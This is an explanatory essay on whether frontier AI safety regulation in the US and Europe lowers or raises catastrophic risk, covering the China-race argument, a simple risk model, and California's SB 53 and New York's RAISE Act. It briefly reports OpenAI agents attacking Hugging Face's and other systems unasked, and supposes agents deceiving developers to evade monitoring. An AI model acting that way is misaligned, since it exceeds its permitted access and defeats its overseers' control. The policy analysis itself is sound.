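# Does tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe lower or raise catastrophic risk?

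## What is the dispute about, and who is on each side?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies and state bodies that train them. Most leading developers are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe are deciding how strictly to regulate them. Supporters of strict rules expect them to make an AI catastrophe less likely. Opponents argue that strict rules could make one more likely, because they slow the most careful developers and let others overtake them. Opponents are most concerned about developers in China, where they expect weaker safety standards and less interest in cooperation.

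People on the two sides often have different catastrophes in mind. One is misuse, in which someone uses an AI system for a biological attack or a cyberattack on a vast scale. Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct them. A third is domination, in which one state or group uses AI to gain political power that nobody can reverse. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at ten million deaths. It concentrates on loss of control but notes that general AI might also give overwhelming military, economic or political power to whoever controls it. People who mainly fear domination by Beijing have a reason to hurry AI development, while those who mainly fear loss of control have a reason to slow every developer down, because an uncontrollable system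 is no safer if it is built in the United States.

In this dispute, a country's lead is how far its best models are ahead of another country's, in months or in capability. Compute is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Feith (2026) told a US Senate committee that the contest with China depends on talent, capital, energy, data and compute. He said compute would probably be decisive, and that the US and its allies have a substantial advantage in it. At an earlier Senate hearing, Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, said access to advanced chips and chip-making tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Arguments about safety law therefore often involve export controls, which limit the sale of such chips and tools to named countries.

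### Early versions of the argument

The claim that restraint by careful actors favours careless ones predates frontier AI models. In 2000 Bill Joy, then chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, proposed "relinquishment", meaning that humanity should give up the technologies that lead to human-level AI. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) answered that nobody could regulate AI research without "empowering the worst nations on earth".

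McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued that states will not give up computing power unilaterally because it brings military advantage, and that if the United States did so, rogue states would have a stronger incentive to develop AI. He thought a treaty would fail for the same reasons that nuclear disarmament has failed with Iran and North Korea, and would be harder to check, because a bomb takes large facilities while AI research "can be done in a garage". He also thought the United States and other advanced industrial nations were likely to take better account of the dangers than other countries would. He therefore wanted the government to fund "friendly AI" through peer-reviewed grants, in the hope that safe systems would gain a head start and help guard against unsafe ones.

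The remark about the garage is out of date, because training a frontier model now takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors are more likely to find than a few researchers with a computer. That weakens the case against treaties, but not the point about acting alone. The claim that America would be the more careful developer had little evidence behind it in 2010. Law & Liberty's *Accelerate Rather than Regulate Artificial Intelligence* supports it by arguing that researchers in less free societies face less social criticism for building malevolent AI. McGinnis also thought that fears of uncontrollable machines were overblown, but most people who make the argument today for safety reasons disagree.

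Sotala and Yampolskiy reported McGinnis's opposition to regulation in their survey, but they themselves listed regulation among the most promising medium-term responses. They wrote that a proposal must make nearly all advanced AI systems safe or keep the rest from doing great harm. This condition is awkward for both sides of the present dispute. A law that binds only American developers does not meet it if Chinese developers carry on regardless, and an American lead meets it only if the leader can use that lead to restrain the others.

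Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought these questions to a wide readership, treats competition mainly as a danger in itself. Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* reports Bostrom's view that arms races would harm safety partly because competing teams could not share what they learn about controlling AI. As a remedy, he leaned towards collaboration, including a "common good principle" under which superintelligence should serve all of humanity. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 28* include a reply from the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who pointed out that many of Bostrom's proposals assume AI will be easy to improve quickly. If progress is slow and difficult, a secretive international project makes much less sense.

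### How China entered the argument over American law

American companies were citing competition with China as a reason not to regulate them before anyone had drafted a frontier AI safety bill. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, traced the argument through debates over competition and privacy law. A press photograph of Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing showed the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, made a similar point in public the next year. In 2021 an industry association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook argued that a set of antitrust bills endangered national security. Former defence officials sent a letter making a similar argument, and *Politico* found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations that large technology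 companies funded or were linked to. In 2022 a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce cited the AI race in arguing against a federal privacy bill.

The same rivalry also led to policies that some of these companies disliked. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American alarm to 2017, when China's government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that OpenAI needed billions in public money and that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at or above human level across most tasks. One official later concluded that Altman had been making a sales pitch. In 2021 a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. The Biden administration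 imposed broad export controls in October 2022.

In 2024, opponents of AI safety bills turned an older argument against them, that regulation at home would help China get ahead. California's legislature was considering SB 1047, which would have made developers test powerful models before release, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on the same day that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said R1 proved Trump was right to revoke the order, because it had hamstrung American companies regardless of whether China would do the same to its own.

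Supporters of a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws made the same argument. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote the leader of a trade organisation who called the moratorium "important in the race against China". They also quote Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, who said in May 2025 that America would win by out-innovating China rather than by adopting "European style regulations". Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want from it). Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, shares the premise that the race matters, and has said that a country behind in AI will fall behind everywhere.

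According to Transformer, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to back candidates who favour the industry and oppose policies that the fund says would help China.

### The positions in late 2026

Two developments in the summer of 2026 unsettled these alignments. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described them that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to advance much faster because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including Hugging Face's, that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei called for a slower pace, as did leaders at OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, so some of the developers whom American rules would bind were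 now asking for restraint.

President Trump rejected the idea. He summed up the stakes as "Whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026), called the safety alarm a "hoax", and said the government already had ample power over AI companies (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Sacks told CBS News that "this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026), and advised Anthropic and OpenAI to slow themselves down if they were worried. House Speaker Mike Johnson agreed that companies could police themselves, and said that America would lose its "edge to China" under a moratorium. Outside government, Leavy argued that a slowdown would be self-sabotage (*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, 2026). Chinese developers already lead in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run,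 and Leavy thinks Amodei's plan would keep American companies from competing there.

The advice to slow down voluntarily is in tension with the argument that a country that slows alone hands the lead to its rivals, because a company that slows alone should expect the same. Sacks and Johnson could answer that another American company would take over, leaving the national lead intact. That answer addresses the fear of Chinese domination but does little to address the fear of losing control of AI, because the company that takes over may be less careful.

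Some members of Congress want binding but narrow rules. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar are working on a bill that would make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have a broader measure that covers company safety plans and would block state laws on AI development for three years. Neither proposal had enough support to pass when Roll Call surveyed Congress in September.

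Amodei wants considerably more, and also takes a hard line on chips. In a June 2026 essay, covered in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the Anthropic chief called for mandatory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei conceded in the essay that transparency laws and export controls, which Anthropic had been promoting until then, were "not enough". By November, Amodei had also proposed legislation that would include outside evaluators inside companies and speed limits on recursive self-improvement, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei still opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

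In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, Amodei said that if the United States and China are evenly matched, both have every reason to keep advancing and nothing to hold them back. A comfortable American lead would give lawmakers room for caution, and chip controls are meant to protect that lead. Amodei has lobbied for those controls. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that after meeting him in February, when Trump had just allowed limited chip sales to China, Senator Elizabeth Warren announced a bill against certain sales.

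Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go furthest, outlawing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and pausing advanced AI development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators. Some Republicans also support slowing down. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the party's Senate nominee in Michigan, said Amodei's September essay had persuaded him that government needed time to catch up.

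Another group denies that there is a race to win. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. Their best example is OpenAI's o1, its first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Transformer adds that China's main AI plan focuses on spreading applications through the economy and does not mention AGI.

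Because knowledge leaks, an American lead was never going to last long, so the United States may lose less from its rules than their opponents suppose. Leakage also means that dangerous capabilities will spread to developers whom those rules do not reach. Arbel and Tokson allow one possible route to a durable lead, recursive self-improvement with exponential returns, but they doubt that the returns would be so large. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, arguing that talk of winning makes sense only if a technological singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, is coming. Amodei's account of the summer of 2026 makes that possibility harder to dismiss than it was when Arbel and Tokson wrote in May, although faster progress does not by itself show that the leader would stay ahead.

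### Who profits from which story

Critics accuse the companies of promoting the race out of self-interest, and they can find plenty of support in the lobbying record. Transformer's history is the fullest account, but Transformer also has an interest in the dispute. The outlet discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, used to be called Open Philanthropy, and under that name it financed two of the research organisations that appear to have shaped Biden's China policy.

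Companies also draw opposite conclusions from the same rivalry, usually ones that suit their business. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". Anthropic competes with Chinese models and wants the chips withheld from China. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* contrasts this stance with those of Nvidia and Microsoft.

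Critics, in turn, accuse AI developers of regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to suit themselves and shut out rivals. Basu reports that Trump's allies in venture capital regard the safety warnings as a ploy by the dominant developers to lock in favourable rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises the proposals from the other side. Karpf thinks Amodei is sincere but finds that all the September proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company wants government to require testing and auditing that it already does, while it prepares to sell shares to the public. Karpf compares evaluators with desks inside Anthropic to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed. Karpf prefers tougher government enforcement, the opposite of what the venture capitalists want. In December, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to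 Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" for the latest proposals outside Anthropic.

Anthropic can point to some costly choices. Chhabra told the Senate that it had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. But that policy also keeps its models from Chinese competitors, so it is weak evidence about motive. Lobbyists and companies with a financial interest may still be right, whether they argue that a law would move development abroad or that a safety rule is needed.

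### Why Europe's position is different

The dispute is mostly American because most frontier developers are American. An American law can regulate how a company trains a model, uses it internally and releases it. The European Union hosts few frontier developers and matters to them mainly as a market, so its rules affect companies that want to sell there. A developer that dislikes those rules can launch late in Europe or stay away, which delays or denies Europeans access but need not slow training in California. If the developer decides instead that one standard for all its customers is simpler, a European rule can change how an American company behaves at home. Europe has little lead of its own to lose, so the warning about handing the lead to China applies to European rules mainly through their effect on American companies.

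Some American politicians also object to European regulation. Cruz cites it as the example of what to avoid. According to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the real threat to AI safety is "any nation other than the United States" setting the global standard, which on its face includes European nations.

Sacks and the Europeans are closer on product liability than the rhetoric suggests. Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than make them seek approval for their models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Europe's strict liability rules, under which a producer can owe damages for a defective product even if it wasn't negligent, start on 9 December 2026.

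## How could a safety law in one country raise risk for the world?

People who warn that safety laws at home would help China rarely set out all the steps of the argument. In the Hoover Institution's version, strict American rules could send talent and investment to "rivals who do not share US values", and readers have to work out for themselves why that would make a catastrophe more likely. The full argument has five premises:

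1. The rules slow the developers they bind.
2. Developers outside the rules do not slow by as much.
3. The unbound developers therefore gain ground, and enough of it to matter.
4. The unbound developers are less careful about catastrophe, or less willing to cooperate in preventing it.
5. The harm from their gain exceeds the safety that the rules produce at home.

Premises 1 to 4 establish that the law has a downside. Only premise 5 compares the downside with the benefit, so a person can accept the first four and still support the law. Amodei comes close to this position. Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Yet he wants Congress to slow American developers by smaller amounts without waiting for China.

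### Which premises the critics deny

Scott Alexander doubts that the rules would slow AI companies much. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), he estimates that the safety bills then under discussion would add one or two percent to the cost of training a model. The United States has about ten times as much compute as China, so the added cost would reduce the largest model it could train from 10 times the size of China's best to 9.8 times. A reply on another blog, *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, accepts most of Alexander's points but not his conclusion, arguing that compliance work also slows other employees. Facebook's legal department is about 2.5 percent of its staff, but the reply puts the strain on the business at far more than that.

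*America First*, a newsletter essay from the summer of 2026, questions whether Chinese developers would keep up their pace if American developers slowed down. If they advance largely by copying public American models, slower American releases would slow them too, even without a treaty. American companies might even keep their lead by improving models internally while releasing them less often, although that would do little to prevent a company from losing control of a model internally. The evidence is thin, mostly social media posts and one researcher's rough estimate, and the essay itself calls the idea speculation. Chinese developers have also invented techniques that American ones now use, so they would still make some progress.

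Other critics doubt that the lost ground matters. Arbel and Tokson think no lead lasts, and Alexander pointed out in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that the winner of the electricity race did not go on to rule the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also count. Leavy sees two ways to win. One is to supply the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, where the Chinese model Qwen is well ahead, with three billion downloads in six months. That lead is valuable to China but seems unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself. The other is to reach superintelligence first, which could matter much more.

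*Contra Scott* includes a decision tree in which safety rules end in disaster if AI improves itself recursively, the first to reach superintelligence wins for good, the race is close, and the rules slow America meaningfully. If AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, losing the race means "we're Europe". A reader commented that even recursive self-improvement might not produce a permanent winner, since a developer that starts a few months later could improve faster and overtake the leader. The reader's main doubt was whether the leader could prevent this, for example by buying up all the chips.

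An article in Lawfare disputes the belief that China is unwilling or unable to regulate its AI industry, but it grants that heavy-handed rules can make a fast-moving field rigid.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think the argument gets the final comparison wrong. Much safety research tests whether a model has become dangerous, which is of little use unless someone can then hold the model back. A racing country has largely given up that option, and it has less time for safety research at each level of capability. On this view, the AI that wins a race is unlikely to be safe, whichever country builds it.

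### The arithmetic

Simple algebra shows which quantities this comparison depends on. Suppose that some developer will build the decisive system, meaning the AI whose behaviour or use settles whether a catastrophe happens. Let *p* be the chance that a developer bound by the law builds it, *r* the risk of catastrophe if so, and *u* the risk if somebody else builds it. The law makes bound developers safer, cutting *r* by *g*. It also slows them, cutting *p* by *d*. Then:

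Risk without the law = *pr* + (1 − *p*)*u*

Risk with the law = (*p* − *d*)(*r* − *g*) + (1 − *p* + *d*)*u*

The law lowers total risk when (*p* − *d*)*g* is greater than *d*(*u* − *r*). The left side is the safety gain, which counts only where developers bound by the law still build the decisive system. The right side is the extra danger where the law leads unbound developers to build it instead. If *u* is no higher than *r*, the right side is zero or less, and any real gain in safety means the law lowers total risk. The case against the law therefore depends on unbound developers being more dangerous as well as faster.

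The law can lower or raise total risk, as two examples show. Their numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. In the first, *p* is 0.9, *r* is 0.20, *u* is 0.30, *g* is 0.04 and *d* is 0.05. Risk without the law is 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30, or 21.0 percent. With the law it is 0.85 × 0.16 + 0.15 × 0.30, or 18.1 percent. The second example keeps *p*, *r* and *d* the same but makes outsiders twice as dangerous (*u* is 0.60) and the law a quarter as effective (*g* is 0.01). Risk is then 24.0 percent without the law and 25.15 percent with it.

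The break-even value of *d* is *pg* / (*u* − *r* + *g*). The table adds two mixed cases, also illustrative.

| *u* | *g* | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Break-even *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 21.0% | 18.1% | 0.26 |
| 0.60 | 0.01 | 24.0% | 25.15% | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 0.04 | 24.0% | 22.6% | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.01 | 21.0% | 20.65% | 0.08 |

With these numbers, the law is harmful only if rivals are more dangerous and the law is also weak. An opponent who believes that Chinese developers are reckless still has to show that the law does little for safety or makes regulated developers lose a lot of ground to them.

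The quantity *d* is a change in probability, not a delay in months. A two-month delay is much more likely to change who comes first if the leader is three months ahead than if it is two years ahead. Alexander thought America's compute advantage was worth one to two years. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reported a US Commerce Department finding that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind.

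A law could also help the developers it binds stay ahead, which would make *d* negative. Alexander's example is California's SB 53, which makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft. Safety advocates also want location tags on chips, which would make smuggling harder. *Contra Scott* argues that the security rules may help less than Alexander suggests, because companies already guard models worth billions and theft does not seem to be driving Chinese progress.

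### When the law changes what rivals do

So far *u* has stayed fixed, but a law in one country can affect how safely others behave. Amodei objects to treating AI risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice", because the odds depend on how people build and govern the technology. That applies to developers outside the law too. If the law cuts *u* by an amount *h*, it lowers total risk when

(*p* − *d*)*g* + (1 − *p* + *d*)*h* is greater than *d*(*u* − *r*).

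A negative *h* means the law makes outsiders more dangerous. In the unfavourable example, the law would break even if it lowered *u* from 60 to about 52 percent. In the favourable example, the benefit would disappear if the law raised *u* from 30 to about 49 percent. These changes are large because outsiders build the decisive system in only 15 percent of cases. If they were more likely to build it, a smaller change in *u* would be enough to reach the break-even point.

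Spreading safety knowledge can lower *u*. In a model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), risk under a long pause by the leader falls from 94 to 47 percent if the follower adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Alexander suggests that American seriousness about safety also helps by giving more room to Chinese officials who want the same. But according to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China could set up an AI safety protocol only because America was ahead. If he is right, a law that shrinks the lead could raise *u*.

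### Counting domination as a catastrophe

Estimates of *u* depend partly on which outcomes people count as catastrophes. Suppose, again for illustration, that AI built by outsiders has a 30 percent chance of causing mass death or loss of control and, if it avoids both, a 43 percent chance of leading to authoritarian domination. Counting domination as a catastrophe raises *u* from 0.30 to about 0.60, which is the difference between the two examples.

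Anthropic has argued for taking this danger seriously. It describes the Chinese Communist Party as the regime most able to use frontier AI to cement authoritarianism, and says the party already uses AI to censor speech, repress dissidents and hack foreign governments. These uses show what the party would probably do at home with better AI. They are weaker evidence that a lead in AI would let it dominate other countries permanently, a claim Bauschard finds "more asserted than demonstrated".

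Anyone who adds domination to *u* should also add it to *r*, since an American company or government could misuse a decisive system too. If the chance of such misuse were 10 percent in cases where no other catastrophe occurred, *r* would rise from 0.20 to 0.28. The law in the unfavourable example would still raise total risk, but by 0.75 percentage points instead of 1.15. The formula also gives every catastrophe the same weight. A reader who thinks human extinction is far worse than lasting tyranny should give domination less weight, which would narrow the gap between *u* and *r*.

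### If there is no single winner

This arithmetic assumes that one system determines the outcome, but several frontier projects might each be capable of causing a catastrophe, whoever is ahead. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 did so even though OpenAI had not won the AI race. A terrorist who wants help with a pathogen needs only a good enough model with weak safeguards, not the best model in the world.

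Suppose that a bound and an unbound developer both build dangerous systems, with independent risks of catastrophe of 0.20 and 0.60. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.80 × 0.40), or 68 percent. A law that cuts the bound developer's risk to 0.19 lowers the total to 67.6 percent. The same weak law raised risk when there was one winner, but it helps here because the order of arrival no longer matters and *d* drops out of the calculation. The reduction is small because the unbound developer's risk is still 0.60. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a more extreme case, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. Safety rules for everyone else would then achieve very little, although they would not make things worse.

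In a formal model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), restraint by one lab cuts the industry's risk from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

The lead matters again if the first developer to build a very powerful system can use it to protect everyone else, by defending against dangerous AI or by stopping others from building it. A careful leader would then remove some of the danger posed by the follower, and slowing that leader would sacrifice some of this protection. Both kinds of risk probably exist. Misuse of widely available models looks more like a hazard that every project adds to, while permanent domination requires something close to a single winner. Which calculation applies, as well as the numbers that go into it, therefore depends partly on which risk a person fears most.

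### Stein-Perlman's cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. Stein-Perlman (2023), in *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, listed the ones that determine how much an American law would slow American developers relative to others, and how bad that would be. He used "China" to stand for any foreign state. In shortened form, the list asks:

- **How much relative slowing would there be?** This depends on how far the rule slows progress, whether leading companies already do what it requires, and whether other countries would adopt it or the United States could enforce it abroad. It also depends on how much American research and leaks help China.
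- **How bad would the direct effects be?** The answer turns on how far behind China is, how well the United States and its allies can deny it compute, and how committed it is to frontier AI. Other questions are how much safer American companies are, how much worse Chinese control of powerful AI would be, and whether a company could move abroad to escape the rule. Having fewer developers at the frontier, in fewer countries, might also be safer in itself.
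- **How bad would the indirect effects be?** The United States might repeal the rule when it saw its lead shrinking. A smaller lead might make coordination between the leading companies harder. And lead time spent now would not be available later.
- **What would happen to diplomacy?** The rule could make China more or less willing to join an agreement.

Most of these questions help estimate *d*, *u* − *r* or *h*. The formula leaves out timing, though, so it can't show when a country should use its lead. A country with a year's lead might use six months of it for safety work now, or save them until its models are more dangerous and the work is more useful. Stein-Perlman asks whether strong rules would come later anyway, and whether later ones would be better. If the answer to both is yes, even a law that passes the break-even test could be worse than waiting.

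He also notes that *g* and *d* tend to move together. A law that requires only what leading companies already do will not slow them or make them much safer. It may still bring less careful companies up to the same standard and stop the leaders from lowering theirs.

He guessed that the government should avoid slowing the leading companies much. He thought it should instead adopt measures that have little effect on speed, such as incident reporting and liability, and restrict the flow of chips, research and model weights abroad. He considered American companies "a lot" safer than Chinese ones and thought China was very unlikely to follow American rules voluntarily. He said he would change his mind if foreign developers were further behind than he believed, or if the leading companies' safety advantage was smaller. These were quick impressions from 2023, and the list has held up better than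 his answers. One commenter expected China to steal whatever America built, which would reduce the value of being ahead.

The best reply to his conclusion is Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point about stopping. Incident reports and tests take little time, but they may prevent little harm if nobody has the authority to delay a dangerous model. A rule that gives someone that authority will sometimes slow the leader, and it may prevent the most harm in those cases.

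### Abiri's attack on the argument

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, disputes the whole case for deregulation. He uses the name "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that every month of extra speed is worth more to national security than the safety that oversight provides. When several countries hold this belief, he argues, each drops its safeguards for fear of the others, and all of them become less safe. He also argues that the belief depends on three assumptions, all of them false.

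Abiri questions the assumption that a burst of speed gives a country a lasting lead in AI. Figures from Stanford's AI Index, which Abiri cites, show the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese model falling from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year. The gaps narrowed even though America had more compute and private investment of $109 billion in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Falling costs, open publication and researchers changing jobs helped knowledge spread.

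Gaps in test scores shrink when the best models approach full marks, so these figures may exaggerate how far China has caught up. More seriously, if American developers are only months ahead, a law that delays them by a few months could have a large *d*. Short leads are a reason not to race only if it matters little who arrives first, and Abiri grants that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

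Abiri next disputes the belief that regulation slows companies down a lot, which he confusingly calls the "low drag" assumption. He argues that good rules can speed things up. A British scheme for testing financial products under supervision cut authorisation times by 40 percent, and the median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Both examples compare a slow approval process with a faster one, so they do not show that companies reach the market sooner with an approval process than without one. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules can be expensive, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which added more than $50 billion a year to American banks' costs.

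The remaining assumption is that developing advanced AI first would increase security more than it would reduce it. Abiri thinks deregulation would make disinformation and cyberattacks worse in the near term, biological weapons easier to build within a few years, and AGI harder to control after that. He is persuasive about dangers that come from American models. But an American law cannot stop someone from misusing a foreign open-weight model, and Abiri himself says such models need coordinated oversight.

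He then answers three arguments for reaching AGI quickly:

- **Democracies should get there first to build in good values.** Abiri replies that authoritarian states could steal or copy the system and modify it. This is a good reason for strict security, but a country can race and guard its models at the same time.
- **Safety researchers need access to the most advanced models.** Abiri points out that researchers already struggle to fix deception in the models they have, and that regulated development would still allow experiments. His claim that the shortage is one of understanding, which "no amount of tinkering" can replace, is harder to support, since experiments on new models are one way to gain understanding.
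- **Early leaders gain compounding advantages, while their safety discoveries help everyone.** Abiri answers with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which he says channelled defensive research and stigmatised offensive programmes. The convention binds nearly every state, however, so it says little about a law that binds one side.

Abiri's argument is strongest against removing oversight altogether, and the ten-year moratorium on state laws would have removed much of it. The argument is less useful for deciding whether a particular new rule would do more good than harm. Abiri writes that precautionary regulation "threatens few downsides" if breakthrough systems never arrive. If they do arrive, the possible downside is *d*(*u* − *r*), which he does not estimate.

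## What do American and European rules ask of frontier developers?

The American and European rules in force in December 2026 mostly require frontier developers to write, publish and follow safety plans and to report serious incidents. European law also requires testing and lets the regulator take a model off the market. Licences to train frontier models, limits on how fast AI may improve, and bans are still proposals. People on both sides of the dispute call all of these measures "regulation", so it is easy to mistake an argument about one for an argument about another.

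| Step | What developers must do | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish a safety plan, follow it, report incidents | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | California's in force, New York's from 1 January 2027 |
| Voluntary testing | Let government or outside auditors check models | Executive order of June 2026, White House Accord | Operating, without penalties |
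| Mandatory testing | Evaluate models and reduce the risks found | EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| Licensing | Satisfy an agency that can block training or release | Amodei's legislative principles | Proposal |
| Speed limit | Wait before using a new model to build the next one | Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait | Proposal, with a 14-day version at Anthropic |
| Ban | Stop building systems with listed abilities | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced, not passed |

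All of these rules and proposals deal at least partly with catastrophic risk. Most American state laws on AI do not. They concentrate on matters such as bias and discrimination, as the law firm Fisher Phillips points out in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Copyright, privacy and consumer protection law also cost AI companies money, and complaints about overregulation often don't distinguish between these laws. A state could repeal its law on biased hiring software without changing its rules on biological weapons. The EU's AI Act combines both kinds of rule in one statute, which makes the phrase "European style regulations" especially unclear.

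### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American statute written to address catastrophic risk from frontier AI. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded start-up with no sales could therefore train a frontier model and face only the lighter duties.

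The law defines catastrophic risk much more broadly than most people in this dispute do. It covers a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The list omits political domination, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

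A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how the company decides whether a model is dangerous and what it does if so. The framework must cover security for unreleased model weights (the trained parameters), the use of outside assessors, and risks from models the company uses internally. But the company chooses its own danger thresholds. The law sets no limit on acceptable risk and gives no official the power to reject a framework. Legislators dropped an earlier requirement for independent audits.

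Still, a company that breaks its own framework breaks the law. It can change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months by default, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, although it may propose another reasonable schedule.

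Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground if nobody was hurt. It could still qualify if, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, the agents had deceived their developer to get around its monitoring and had materially increased catastrophic risk by doing so.

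The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company near the $500 million revenue threshold, and negligible for the largest developers. The bigger deterrents are probably bad publicity and the risk that a plaintiff's lawyer could use a broken promise against the developer.

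New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, started out stricter. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after negotiating changes. On 27 March 2026 she signed the final amendments, which removed that prohibition and replaced much of the text with language from California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the original act applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, while the final one uses California's definition.

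New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company cannot avoid it by training elsewhere. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, far less than California allows. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

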